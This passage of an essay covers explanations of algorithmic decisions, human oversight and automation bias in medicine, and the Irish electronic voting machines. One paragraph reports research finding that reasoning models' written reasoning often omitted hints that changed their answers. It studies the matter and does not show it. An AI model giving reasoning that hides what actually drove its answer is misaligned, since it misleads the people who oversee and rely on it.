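The second premise is doubtful even if people and machines are equally opaque. Engineers can rerun a network on the same case with one fact changed, and redesign it if they dislike the result. Nobody can do either to a judge, and judges have a right to privacy that software lacks. If making a machine more transparent takes little effort, its makers have a reason to do it, even if people can't be made more transparent. Zerilli and colleagues themselves regard transparency as desirable, though they warn that too much technical detail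 can make a decision harder to understand.

How much detail about a system is useful depends on who needs it. A list of weights would not help a driver who was refused cheap insurance. Investigators of the Lion Air crash that killed 189 people needed to understand the software that pushed the Boeing 737 Max's nose down, because its designers had let it depend heavily on a single sensor. That software was not a deep network, but engineers investigating a network's failure would also need its design, training data and weights.

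Part of the double standard may come from a mistake about people. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people demand more transparency from algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide (reported in Young, 2022, for the British Psychological Society). If so, the charge of a double standard is a good objection to banning a network for failing a test that no judge could pass, but a poor objection to asking its makers for checks they can easily do.

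### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

The first premise in Hill's version depends on how well people know their own reasons. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position when asked why they had chosen a pair.

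Petter Johansson and colleagues later asked people which of two photographed faces was more attractive, then used sleight of hand to show them the face they had rejected. Most people did not notice and gave reasons for a choice they had never made, an effect usually called choice blindness. The choices in both experiments were trivial, and the options were often hard to tell apart. A judge who spends weeks on a written judgment may know her reasons better. Still, the experiments show that people can sincerely and fluently give the wrong reasons for their decisions.

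One defence of human reasons is that giving them changes what people do next. In follow-up experiments, people kept choosing the face they had defended by mistake. Others who had unknowingly defended a political view opposite to their own still leaned towards it a week later, especially if they had given reasons. On this account, someone who states a reason makes a commitment, and other people criticise her if she breaks it. A doctor who says she prescribed a drug because of a fever will tend to treat fever as a reason in future, even if something else influenced her the first time. Programs that explain a network do not change what the network does next.

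This is a real difference, but it helps later patients more than the one whose case the doctor has already decided. It also helps only if someone compares what a person says with what she does over many cases. Colleagues may do this in a hospital, but few people do it for judges deciding on bail. The New York bail judges and Goldberg's psychologists were inconsistent enough that simple imitations of them outperformed them, so they cannot have followed their commitments very closely.

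Language models can now write out their reasoning before they answer, but a person who reads only that reasoning can miss what changed the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time.

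Those models date from early 2025. A model can use a hint without writing anything down, but Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found later that year that written reasoning was much more revealing when a task was too hard for the model to complete without it. The reasoning is therefore better evidence when the model needed it to reach the answer, though a reader often can't tell whether it did.

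The reason a person or a language model gives for a decision is therefore weak evidence of what caused it. Changing one fact in the case and checking whether the decision changes gives better evidence. Researchers can do this with judges only by comparing groups, as in the war crimes experiment, but anyone with access to a model can do it for a single defendant in minutes.

### Predicting errors and contesting decisions

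A hospital that wants an explanation so that it can predict a system's errors may be able to use the system's track record of accuracy instead, but someone who wants to challenge a decision about herself cannot. Suppose a benefits office refuses a woman's disability claim and tells her that 95% of the system's refusals are correct. The figure may reassure the office, but she cannot tell from it whether her refusal is one of the 5% that are wrong, or which fact to dispute.

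Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases a moral right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy. This is people's ability to present their interests and values to those who make decisions about them, and to adjust their conduct to the decision-makers' rules. It matters most in institutions that have power over people and are hard to leave, such as a welfare office. Vredenburgh argues that people in this position need to know which rules produced a decision and what justifies those rules, and that institutions can provide this information without too great a burden. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes that lawyers dispute whether European data protection law already grants such a right.

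Some useful explanations don't require anyone to understand the whole model. An insurer could tell a driver that he would have qualified for its cheapest rate if no more than 10% of his driving had been at night. He can check the figure for night driving and change his habits, and the insurer can confirm the statement by running the model again. This avoids Rudin's objection to imitations, because the statement is about what the model itself does. But it doesn't justify counting night driving against him, so someone at the insurer still has to defend that rule.

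Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that showing why an algorithm's decision is correct does more to help people contest decisions and avoid bad outcomes than showing how the algorithm reached it. That seems right for a patient being tested for cancer, who mainly wants to know whether she has it. It is riskier for a job applicant. If a model rejects her because she is a woman, and the employer can show that she also lacked experience, the justification may be sound and still conceal the discrimination. To discover it, she would need to know how the model reached its decision.

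According to a notice from the research group MINT, *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg reject a general right to explanation, which they consider often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. An explanation does little for someone who cannot appeal. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl also look beyond explanation, to a duty to give each person's case due consideration. An official who cannot tell whether a score reflects anything relevant to the claimant may fail in that duty even if the claimant never asks for an explanation.

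The comparison with aspirin is less convincing outside medicine. A patient and her doctor usually want the same result, and she can refuse the treatment. A defendant hasn't agreed to the risk score, and the prosecutor may want the opposite outcome. Even if the score is very accurate, he can't challenge the reasoning behind it when no one can explain it.

### Relying on machines and trusting them

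Baier's view that trust requires good will implies that people can rely on machines but never trust them. C. Thi Nguyen defends a wider view, in which trusting something means depending on it without questioning it. A doctor can trust a neural network in this sense, just as a climber can trust a rope.

The choice between these views makes little difference to whether a hospital should use a network, since the hospital needs the same evidence of accuracy either way. It matters more for what else people are entitled to expect. Patients can expect a doctor to stand by the reason she gives for a prescription, and can complain if she doesn't. When a program prints the same reason, nobody has to stand by it unless its makers or the hospital have agreed to answer for it. Readers may therefore trust humanlike explanations more than they should, because they assume a commitment that nobody has made.

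Baier's distinction also affects whom people can reasonably blame. If a network misses a woman's cancer, she may be disappointed in it, but she can be betrayed only by a person or an organisation, such as a company that exaggerated its test results or a hospital that used the network on a scanner nobody had checked.

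## How well people catch a machine's errors

A hospital or court that adopts a system nobody fully understands usually leaves the final decision to a person, and some laws require this. This arrangement, known as human oversight, depends on the person noticing wrong outputs and accepting right ones. Experimenters can test both abilities by giving people a mix of both kinds of output and recording how they respond to each.

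### Lost practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation changes the work of industrial plant operators. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to and leave the rest to the operators, who mostly watch the machinery and take over when something goes wrong, often in unusual and difficult conditions. Because operators no longer run the plant every day, they get little practice. Bainbridge added that even a well-motivated person can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. She concluded that the plants whose automatic controls hardly ever fail may need to spend the most on training their operators.

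Anyone who checks a very accurate system is looking for rare errors, and people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for target objects in images resembling baggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

The best-known evidence that doctors lose skill by working with deep learning is a 2025 study of four Polish colonoscopy centres by Budzyń and colleagues. The centres had introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients after it.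 Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Critics replied that other things had changed between the two periods. The centres carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those done with the software, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Even with the software, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier, although such software usually raises detection in trials. Either these very experienced doctors lost more skill in three months than the software could make up for, or something else changed as well. The study gives hospitals a reason to keep checking how well their staff work unaided, but it doesn't prove that the software caused the decline.

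### Aversion and appreciation

Overseers can also fail by rejecting a system that is right. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported experiments in 2015 in which participants could tie their earnings to a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, for example of how well business students would do. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the person. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

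In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite tendency, which they called algorithm appreciation. People changed their estimates more when they believed advice came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

Dietvorst's and Logg's results are compatible, because Dietvorst's participants turned against a model after seeing it fail, while Logg's had mostly not seen the algorithm's record. Irlenbusch concludes from his survey of experiments that people don't have one general attitude to algorithms. In forecasting tasks, experience and feedback reduce aversion because people learn how the algorithm's record compares with their own. Time pressure also reduces it, but only because people become less sure of their own forecasts. Some apparent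 aversion is a wish to stay in control. In one study he cites, participants underused both human and AI agents, even though the agents were demonstrably better at the task.

Blame can make people either more or less willing to rely on a machine. Irlenbusch describes experienced workers who resisted an algorithm because they felt accountable for the consequences of accepting bad advice. But when a choice was morally awkward and affected real donations, participants handed it to an AI system more often than to another person. In a further experiment, people who had delegated a task were treated more leniently if a machine failed at it than if a person did. An official who expects criticism for overruling a computer, but not for following it, therefore has a reason to follow it whatever she thinks of its output.

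How much people say they trust a machine is a poor guide to whether they check its work. In a 2025 survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, fewer than half of respondents were willing to trust AI, but about two thirds used it regularly. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, reviewed six studies and found that most had recorded stated trust or willingness to use a system. Few had recorded what people did after it made a mistake. In one of the six, an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, people's trust ratings fell modestly after they were exposed to AI errors, and their reliance fell even less. In another, the level of risk affected people's stated trust more than their reliance. This is a small set of studies, but it suggests that asking hospital staff whether they trust a system won't reveal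 whether they check it.

### Automation bias among doctors

Automation bias can lead people to miss a problem because a system did not flag it, or to act on a system's wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers found both errors with older automation, in settings such as aviation, and have since found automation bias in medical diagnosis with AI.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured how often radiologists follow wrong advice. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers supplied a suggested rating for each mammogram and presented it as the output of a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning,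 gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. But every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the gap between the columns combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. The experiment doesn't show how these radiologists would have rated the same 12 mammograms unaided. A wrong rating doesn't always mean a missed cancer, and a hospital probably wouldn't keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time.

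*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers check 20 brain scans for bulges in blood vessels, with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked a bulge that was not there, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable when working alone but only 23.3% when they saw the mark. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the study is weak evidence that experience gives complete protection. But together with Dratsch's results, it suggests that hospitals should be especially careful about leaving junior staff to check AI results.

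A language model gives doctors a fluent written argument instead of a mark on an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025 in which 44 doctors each diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

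The doctors given the altered advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, scores on those cases must have been about 23 percentage points lower. The training did not protect doctors completely, but every participant had received it, so the trial can't show whether it helped.

A model can improve doctors' average accuracy even though some of its advice misleads them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), the accuracy of 46 doctors rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a model's help. Doctors who had been wrong adopted the model's correct answer 64% of the time, and doctors who had been right resisted its wrong answer 65% of the time.

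When the model's advice came with a supporting citation, doctors adopted correct answers 77% of the time, compared with 34% without one. But they resisted wrong answers only 35% of the time with a citation, compared with 92% without. The citations evidently made the advice more persuasive without helping doctors tell whether it was right.

Doctors may also gain little from a model that is better than they are. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 50 doctors. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the doctors with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

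These experiments used written cases or selected scans, and doctors may behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real consultations, compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who didn't. A classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets. This is evidence against doctors copying the chatbot's output wholesale, but it doesn't show whether they would have noticed a wrong assessment.

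### Two together against the better one alone

If people could reliably tell good advice from bad, a person with an AI system should do at least as well as either alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this by pooling 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

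On average, people and AI together did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The combination did worse than the AI when the AI was the better of the two (g = −0.54), and better than the person when the person was (g = 0.46). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

Vaccaro and colleagues discuss a study that used the same design for several tasks. People detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. In identifying birds in pictures, people were 81% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human oversight would be least useful with the systems that outperform people by the most, which organisations also have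 the most reason to adopt.

The same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. Still, because the results agree with the earlier analysis, the pattern is less likely to be peculiar to older systems.

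Most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. In a typical study, participants worked through 30 cases in one session, with no practice, and never learned the correct answers. Only ten papers included conditions in which participants received this feedback. With it, humans and AI together scored 0.12 above the better of the two alone, and without it 0.17 below, though neither estimate was clearly different from zero.

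The contrast was larger when the AI also explained its answers. Explanations were associated with a loss of 0.31 without feedback and a gain of 0.30 with it. That makes sense if people can use outcomes to learn which explanations to believe. But the gain comes from only 24 results, and none of the studies varied feedback alone. The reply is therefore a good reason to test feedback directly, but it doesn't overturn the finding that most combinations tested so far fell short.

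Berger and colleagues also found why giving people the AI's advice had worked less well than the tiebreaker rule, in which a second person settles disagreements between the first person and the AI. People switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right and theirs was wrong, and they kept their own answer 80% of the time when it was right and the AI's was wrong. On those averages, advice would correct about seven of every 100 cases and introduce errors in about three.

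The people in Berger's datasets stuck to their own answers, while Dratsch's radiologists often deferred to the suggestions they were shown. One reason may be that people in some of Berger's datasets recorded their own answer before they saw the AI's, whereas the radiologists saw a suggestion with each mammogram from the start.

### When a reviewer adds errors

A reviewer who catches some of a model's errors can still make the overall result worse. Suppose a model errs in 2% of cases, and a reviewer corrects 30% of its errors but replaces 3% of its correct answers with wrong ones. In 10,000 cases, the model makes 200 errors and the reviewer corrects 60, leaving 140. She also introduces 294 errors among the 9,800 correct answers. The total is 434 errors, or about 4.3%, more than twice the model's own rate. She would not seem reckless, because she accepts the model's answer in more than 96%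 of cases.

Let e be the model's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and o the share of its correct answers that she wrongly overrides. Then

error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o

Review lowers the error rate only if the errors it adds, (1 − e)o, are fewer than the errors it removes, ec. Rearranging gives

o < ec / (1 − e)

With e = 0.02 and c = 0.30, the break-even point is 0.006 / 0.98, or about 0.6%. A reviewer who overrides more than about one correct answer in 163 therefore adds more errors than they remove. The table shows the results when the same reviewer, with c at 30% and o at 3%, checks weaker models.

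| Model's error rate | Error rate after review | Break-even override rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.3% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 16.4% | 7.5% |

The reviewer improves the results of the two weaker models but worsens those of the best one. An organisation that found human review useful with an early version of a system therefore can't assume that review will still help after the system improves.

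The formula counts all errors equally, which may be wrong. With the most accurate model, the reviewer prevents 60 errors and adds 294, so her work is worthwhile only if an error she prevents does at least 4.9 times as much harm as one she adds. That could easily be true if she catches missed cancers but adds unnecessary further tests. Her work is harder to defend if she stops overpayments but adds a larger number of wrongful refusals of benefits.

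### What makes oversight work

An organisation can't tell whether its reviewers help unless it measures how often they catch errors and how often they override correct answers. This requires cases with known answers. Airport security services project images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags and record whether the screener reports them. A hospital could mix past scans, some with deliberately wrong machine outputs, into a radiologist's work. Telling her how she did would give her the feedback that most experiments left out. Judging by Wolfe's results, seeing errors more often should also help her notice them.

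Feedback also helps people who overrate themselves. Irlenbusch cites research on managers who were reluctant to leave hiring decisions to a more accurate algorithm because they overestimated their own ability. They delegated more after receiving feedback on their errors.

Reviewers are also less likely to be swayed by a wrong output if they record their own judgement before seeing it. But they must then examine every case in full, which loses much of the time the system was meant to save. And since people often cling to an answer they have already given, another person may need to settle disagreements between the reviewer and the system. A hospital might reserve this arrangement for decisions where a mistake would be serious and hard to reverse.

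Reviewers also need enough time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which medical professionals assessed pathology images with AI advice. Time pressure strengthened anchoring, the pull of a suggestion on a person's own estimate. More experienced participants relied less on the AI, which may also have led them to ignore some good advice. An employer who responds to new software by giving each reviewer more cases may weaken the checking that was supposed to make the software safe.

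Warnings may help reviewers decide where to spend their time. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light signal based on ratings by three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

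However, the researchers had planted those errors. A model's own mistakes may be harder for other models to detect, because leading models often make the same ones. Dratsch, in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, suggests showing users the probability of each output and making them feel accountable for their decisions. In the 2024 meta-analysis, displaying the AI's confidence made no clear difference on average. It can help only if the system is well calibrated for the cases at hand.

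Finally, reviewers need the power to overrule the system and a reason to use it well. Irlenbusch cites a study in which people improved loan evaluations by correcting bad recommendations, especially when they had plenty of information about the case. In other studies, managers overrode algorithms to pursue their own aims, and evaluators screening teachers in Ghana ignored the AI's recommendations and returned to idiosyncratic grading. The Ghana system did better without them. Most of the judges who overrode a bail algorithm also did worse than it would have done. An employer could learn which reviewers use this power well by following Meehl's idea of logging disagreements and checking later who was right. The employer also has to protect a reviewer who disagrees with the system for good reasons, even when she turns out to be wrong, because otherwise her safest course is to approve everything.

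## The Irish electronic voting machines

Irish election staff who doubted a result from one of the country's electronic voting machines would have had no way to check it, because the machine held the only record of each vote. A radiologist who doubts a computer's reading, by contrast, can look at the scan again. Ireland spent about €55 million on the project and never used the machines nationwide. Before the government abandoned it, an independent commission examined the system for more than two years and published its findings. The machines ran rule-based software without deep learning. Everyone could agree on what the software was meant to do, but they disagreed about how to tell whether it had done it.

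### How Ireland votes and counts

Irish voters rank the candidates in order of preference, and each constituency elects several members of parliament. A candidate is elected on reaching a quota:

quota = ⌊valid votes / (seats + 1)⌋ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding down. In Dublin North in 2002, 43,942 valid votes and four seats gave a quota of 8,789. If a candidate has more votes than the quota, officials pass the surplus to those voters' next choices. If nobody has a surplus to pass on, they eliminate the candidate with the fewest votes and transfer that candidate's votes instead. They repeat these steps until they have filled the seats. By hand this can take days, and a mistake early on can change who goes out next and therefore every later step.

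The count also involves some chance. To transfer a surplus, officials move only some of the ballot papers, and which ones they move depends on how they mixed the papers at the start. The electronic system imitated this with a random number generator. Two correct counts of the same ballots can therefore differ slightly unless both begin with the ballots in the same order.

The Dutch company Nedap made the machines. A voter pressed buttons beside the candidates' names in order of preference, checked a small display and pressed another button to cast the vote. The machine stored the vote on a removable cartridge called a ballot module. Staff took the modules to a count centre and loaded the votes into a PC, where separate election management software mixed and counted them. The system did not print a copy of the vote for the voter to check.

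The government had sensible reasons for the change. An official told a committee of the Oireachtas (2003), the Irish parliament, that the aim was to make elections faster, more accurate and easier for voters, and to end the waste of spoiled votes. Voters had spoiled more than 20,000 ballots at the 2002 general election, 1.1% of those cast. Someone who writes "1" beside two names on a paper ballot loses her vote, but a machine can reject the second "1".

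### From trial to scrap

The project lasted ten years, and short accounts sometimes run its separate endings together.

| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2002 | Three constituencies used the machines at the general election, and several used them at a referendum on the Nice Treaty |
| 2004 | The government halted the nationwide roll-out planned for June |
| 2006 | The Commission on Electronic Voting published its second report |
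| 2009 | The government dropped the project |
| 2012 | The government sold the machines for scrap, for €70,267 |

The scrap dealer paid a little over €9 for each of the roughly 7,500 machines.

The government set up the Commission in early 2004, after public concern about the system. Its members, according to The Irish Times' *Terms of reference*, were a retired judge as chair, the clerks of both houses of parliament, and the heads of two public bodies for science and technology. The *Electoral (Amendment) Act 2004*, as published by the Law Reform Commission, gave them until 1 May to report on whether the system was secret and accurate enough for the elections on 11 June.

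The Commission's interim report did not recommend using the system, because the Commission could not satisfy itself in the time available that the system was accurate and secret enough. The report did not find that the machines miscounted. According to The Irish Times' *Commission on Electronic Voting*, the Commission's experts confirmed that the software could count accurately in most situations, including unusual ones. They also ran small elections from beginning to end, and the system recorded and counted those votes correctly. In effect, the Commission put the burden of proof on the government rather than on the machines' critics.

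### Whether a real election went wrong

Nobody ever showed that the machines had miscounted a real Irish election. This is fairly good evidence that they counted the recorded votes correctly, because anyone with a computer can repeat the count. Election officials published about 138,000 ballots from the three constituencies that used the machines in the 2002 general election as anonymous lists of preferences, and researchers who study voting methods have used them ever since.

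A recount of this kind starts from the votes the machines stored. Suppose a voter pressed the button for Nolan and the machine recorded a vote for Byrne. The published list would contain a vote for Byrne, and every recount would repeat the mistake. The voter could not discover it either, because ballots are secret and she cannot tell which one in the list is hers. The clean record is therefore weak evidence that the machines recorded votes correctly, since an error at that stage would probably have left no trace.

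Publishing the ballots also put secrecy at risk. Meath had 14 candidates, whom a voter could rank in more than 87 billion complete orders. A vote buyer could specify the first preference and an unusual order for the other 13, then look for that order in the published list to check that the voter had complied. Other evidence that lets voters check their own ballots can create the same risk.

### What the Commission tested

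In *Secrecy, Accuracy and Testing of the Chosen Electronic Voting System*, the Commission on Electronic Voting describes tests on 739 ballot modules and 739 machines, about a tenth of the machines the government had bought. The Commission reviewed the hardware design without access to the wiring diagrams.

To test the counting software, the Commission's experts compared it with a second program written to follow the same election rules. They ran both programs on more than 100,000 test elections. Wherever the results differed, at least one program had to be wrong, and the experts could work out from the law which.

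They found a rare error in how the software chose between tied candidates. Suppose Byrne and Nolan are tied in last place with 2,000 votes each, and one must be eliminated. Irish law eliminates whichever of them had fewer first preferences. If those are equal too, officials look for the earliest count at which their totals differed, and draw lots only if the totals never did. In certain ties, the software eliminated the wrong candidate. The screen then misreported the choice, so an official watching the count would have been misled.

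In a close contest, the fault could change who took the last seat. If the program wrongly eliminated Byrne, 2,000 ballots would move to those voters' next choices, while Nolan stayed in to collect transfers from others. But the fault was manageable, because the experts could compare the program's choice with a written rule, and a programmer could correct the relevant lines and run the 100,000 elections again.

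Earlier endorsements did not guarantee that the software was free of such faults. In November 2004, a minister told the Oireachtas (2004) that since 2001 the government had commissioned extensive tests from accredited institutes and companies, including a code review, and that all the results endorsed the system. *A submission regarding accuracy and security*, which a member of the public had already sent to the Commission, compared the system with OpenSSL, a widely used security program of similar size, about 200,000 lines of code. Experts had reviewed OpenSSL many times and were still finding errors in it. The submission also pointed out that the same person had played an important part in both reviews of the Irish code, so they were really two phases of one review.

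The Commission's parallel program was better evidence because other people had written it. Two teams can still misread a rule in the same way, however, and comparing their programs' results would not reveal the shared error.

Two other problems were harder to fix by correcting a few lines of code. Someone with access to the count centre's PC could edit the vote files without leaving any sign. The suppliers also produced a new version of the software for each election, so even perfect test results applied to a program that nobody would use again. Many people who wrote to the Commission had anticipated this problem. The Commission lists among their main requests that the software used on election day be exactly the version that experts had tested and certified. They also asked for a paper record that each voter could check.

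### Being accurate and being able to show it

The Commission distinguished two senses of accuracy. A voting system has fundamental accuracy if it records and counts the votes correctly, and demonstrable accuracy if an independent observer can confirm that it does.

A system can produce a correct result without giving anyone a way to check it. Suppose two towns each hold an election, and both results are right. The first town counted votes with a program and kept no ballots. The second counted paper ballots by hand in front of the candidates and stored them in sealed boxes. If a losing candidate disputes the result, officials in the second town can open the boxes and recount. Officials in the first can only say that the program passed its tests, which they would also say if it had miscounted.

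The 100,000 test elections showed that one version of the software nearly always counted correctly when given a list of votes. They could not show that the copy running on election night was the tested version, that nobody had edited the files, or that the list matched the buttons voters had pressed.

Elections depend on demonstrable accuracy more than most decisions do. A missed tumour grows and the patient comes back, but later events never reveal that the wrong candidate won a seat. The losing side in an election also has to accept the result, and it has little reason to trust the assurances of a government that the result keeps in power.

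### The comparison with paper

In its second report (2006), the Commission compared the machines with the paper system that Ireland already used.

| Concern | Better system |
|---|---|
| Spoiled votes | Machines |
| Small errors in counting | Machines |
| Large errors that nobody notices | Paper |
| Auditing how votes were recorded | Paper |

People who count ballots by hand often make small mistakes, such as putting a ballot on the wrong pile, and these can decide a seat. In Limerick West in 2002, a sitting member of parliament lost to a party colleague by one vote. A correct program does not misplace ballots, however many times it counts them.

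Large errors are harder to make with paper ballots than with software. To move 5,000 paper ballots from one candidate to another, someone would have to handle every one of them in front of party representatives who are watching for that. A software fault or a deliberate change to the software can move 5,000 votes as easily as five, and can do so in every constituency at once. Paper ballots also preserve what voters marked, so officials can recheck them if they doubt a total.

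The Commission concluded that paper was "moderately superior". That verdict depended on how the Commission weighed different errors, much as a hospital's choice of threshold depends on how it weighs missed cancers against false alarms. Some votes were certain to be lost to spoiling at every election, but they came from supporters of many candidates and would seldom have changed who won. A large hidden error was unlikely, but it could have put the wrong people in government without anyone finding out. It seems right to give the hidden error more weight, even though nobody could say how probable it was.

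The verdict also applied only to the system as it was at the time. The minister told the Oireachtas (2006) that the Commission could recommend the voting and counting equipment, subject to further work, and that many of its recommendations involved only minor changes. The Commission considered the software inside the voting machines adequate, though it needed small modifications and more analysis to confirm its reliability. But the Commission could not recommend the election management software, which prepared the elections and counted the votes.

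### Too harsh or too lenient

The government and the opposition both used the second report to support their positions in parliament on the day it came out, as recorded in Oireachtas' *Leaders' Questions* (2006). An opposition leader called the machines a dud that had cost €60 million. The Taoiseach, or prime minister, put the investment at €46 million and presented the report as validating it overall.

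The suppliers thought that critics misunderstood the machine, which they described as a dedicated device that could only do the job it was built for, unlike a general-purpose computer. Jan Groenendaal, whose company wrote the election software, said he would like to see someone make one play chess. In October 2006, three months after the Commission had given the hardware its conditional approval, a Dutch campaign group led by the computer security specialist Rop Gonggrijp played chess on a machine closely related to the Irish one. The group also showed that a person with a few minutes' access could replace the machine's memory chips with ones that falsified votes. The Netherlands later went back to paper ballots.

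An attacker would first have to get at the machines, as Nedap could fairly answer, and ballot boxes need guarding too. But altered chips could stay in a machine through years of storage and several elections, while a stolen ballot box affects one polling station on one day, and people notice it is missing. The demonstration therefore weakened the Commission's more favourable finding, which concerned the part of the system it had thought nearly ready.

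Other critics had thought from the start that the Commission was too gentle. *Critical report on Irish e-voting system released* (2006), from EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, observed that the "further work" sounds minor in the opening pages of the Commission's report but is extensive in the detail. Joe McCarthy, a persistent critic of the project, counted 41 recommended changes. In *Time to scrap the e-voting machines after a shocking waste of money*, he pointed out that the government had limited the inquiry to secrecy and accuracy, so nobody had tested whether the system was fit for its purpose or worth the money.

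A reader commenting on Schneier (2004), *Electronic Voting in Ireland*, a post by the security specialist Bruce Schneier, objected more fundamentally to the Commission's earlier work. The reader thought nobody knew how to make paperless voting as secure overall as paper voting, whereas the Commission seemed to treat the problems as incidental ones to be overcome before the machines went into service. If the reader is right, voters would have had no way to tell whether the machine had recorded what they chose, even if the government had carried out every one of the 41 recommendations that left the machines paperless.

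The critics were right about the main weakness, but they should have directed part of their complaint at the government. Parliament had asked the Commission about one particular system and had not asked it to design a better one.

### Making the result independent of the software

In 2006 Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and John Wack, of the American standards agency NIST, proposed a test that separates systems like Ireland's from safer ones. They called a voting system software-independent if an undetected change or error in its software cannot cause an undetectable change or error in the outcome.

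The definition allows the software to have faults, even unnoticed ones, as long as a wrong result leaves evidence from which someone could discover the error. The Irish system did not meet this definition, because a machine that recorded the wrong preferences would have produced files, totals and recounts that all agreed with one another. A system in which voters mark paper and a scanner counts it meets the definition even if the scanner is faulty, because officials can compare its totals with the papers.

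Rivest and Wack also described a stronger version, in which officials can correct a wrong outcome without holding the election again. Paper ballots usually allow this, since a full hand count gives the right result. If a system could only detect the error, officials would not know who had won.

A voting machine's printout is good evidence of voters' choices only if they read it, and many don't. In 2020 Matthew Bernhard and colleagues at the University of Michigan held a mock election with machines that secretly changed one choice on every printed ballot. When nobody prompted them to check, fewer than one in ten voters reported the change. The voters resembled the reviewers who accept a computer's wrong output because they see no reason to look closely. Voters who mark the paper by hand don't need to check a machine's version of their choices, although they can still make mistakes.

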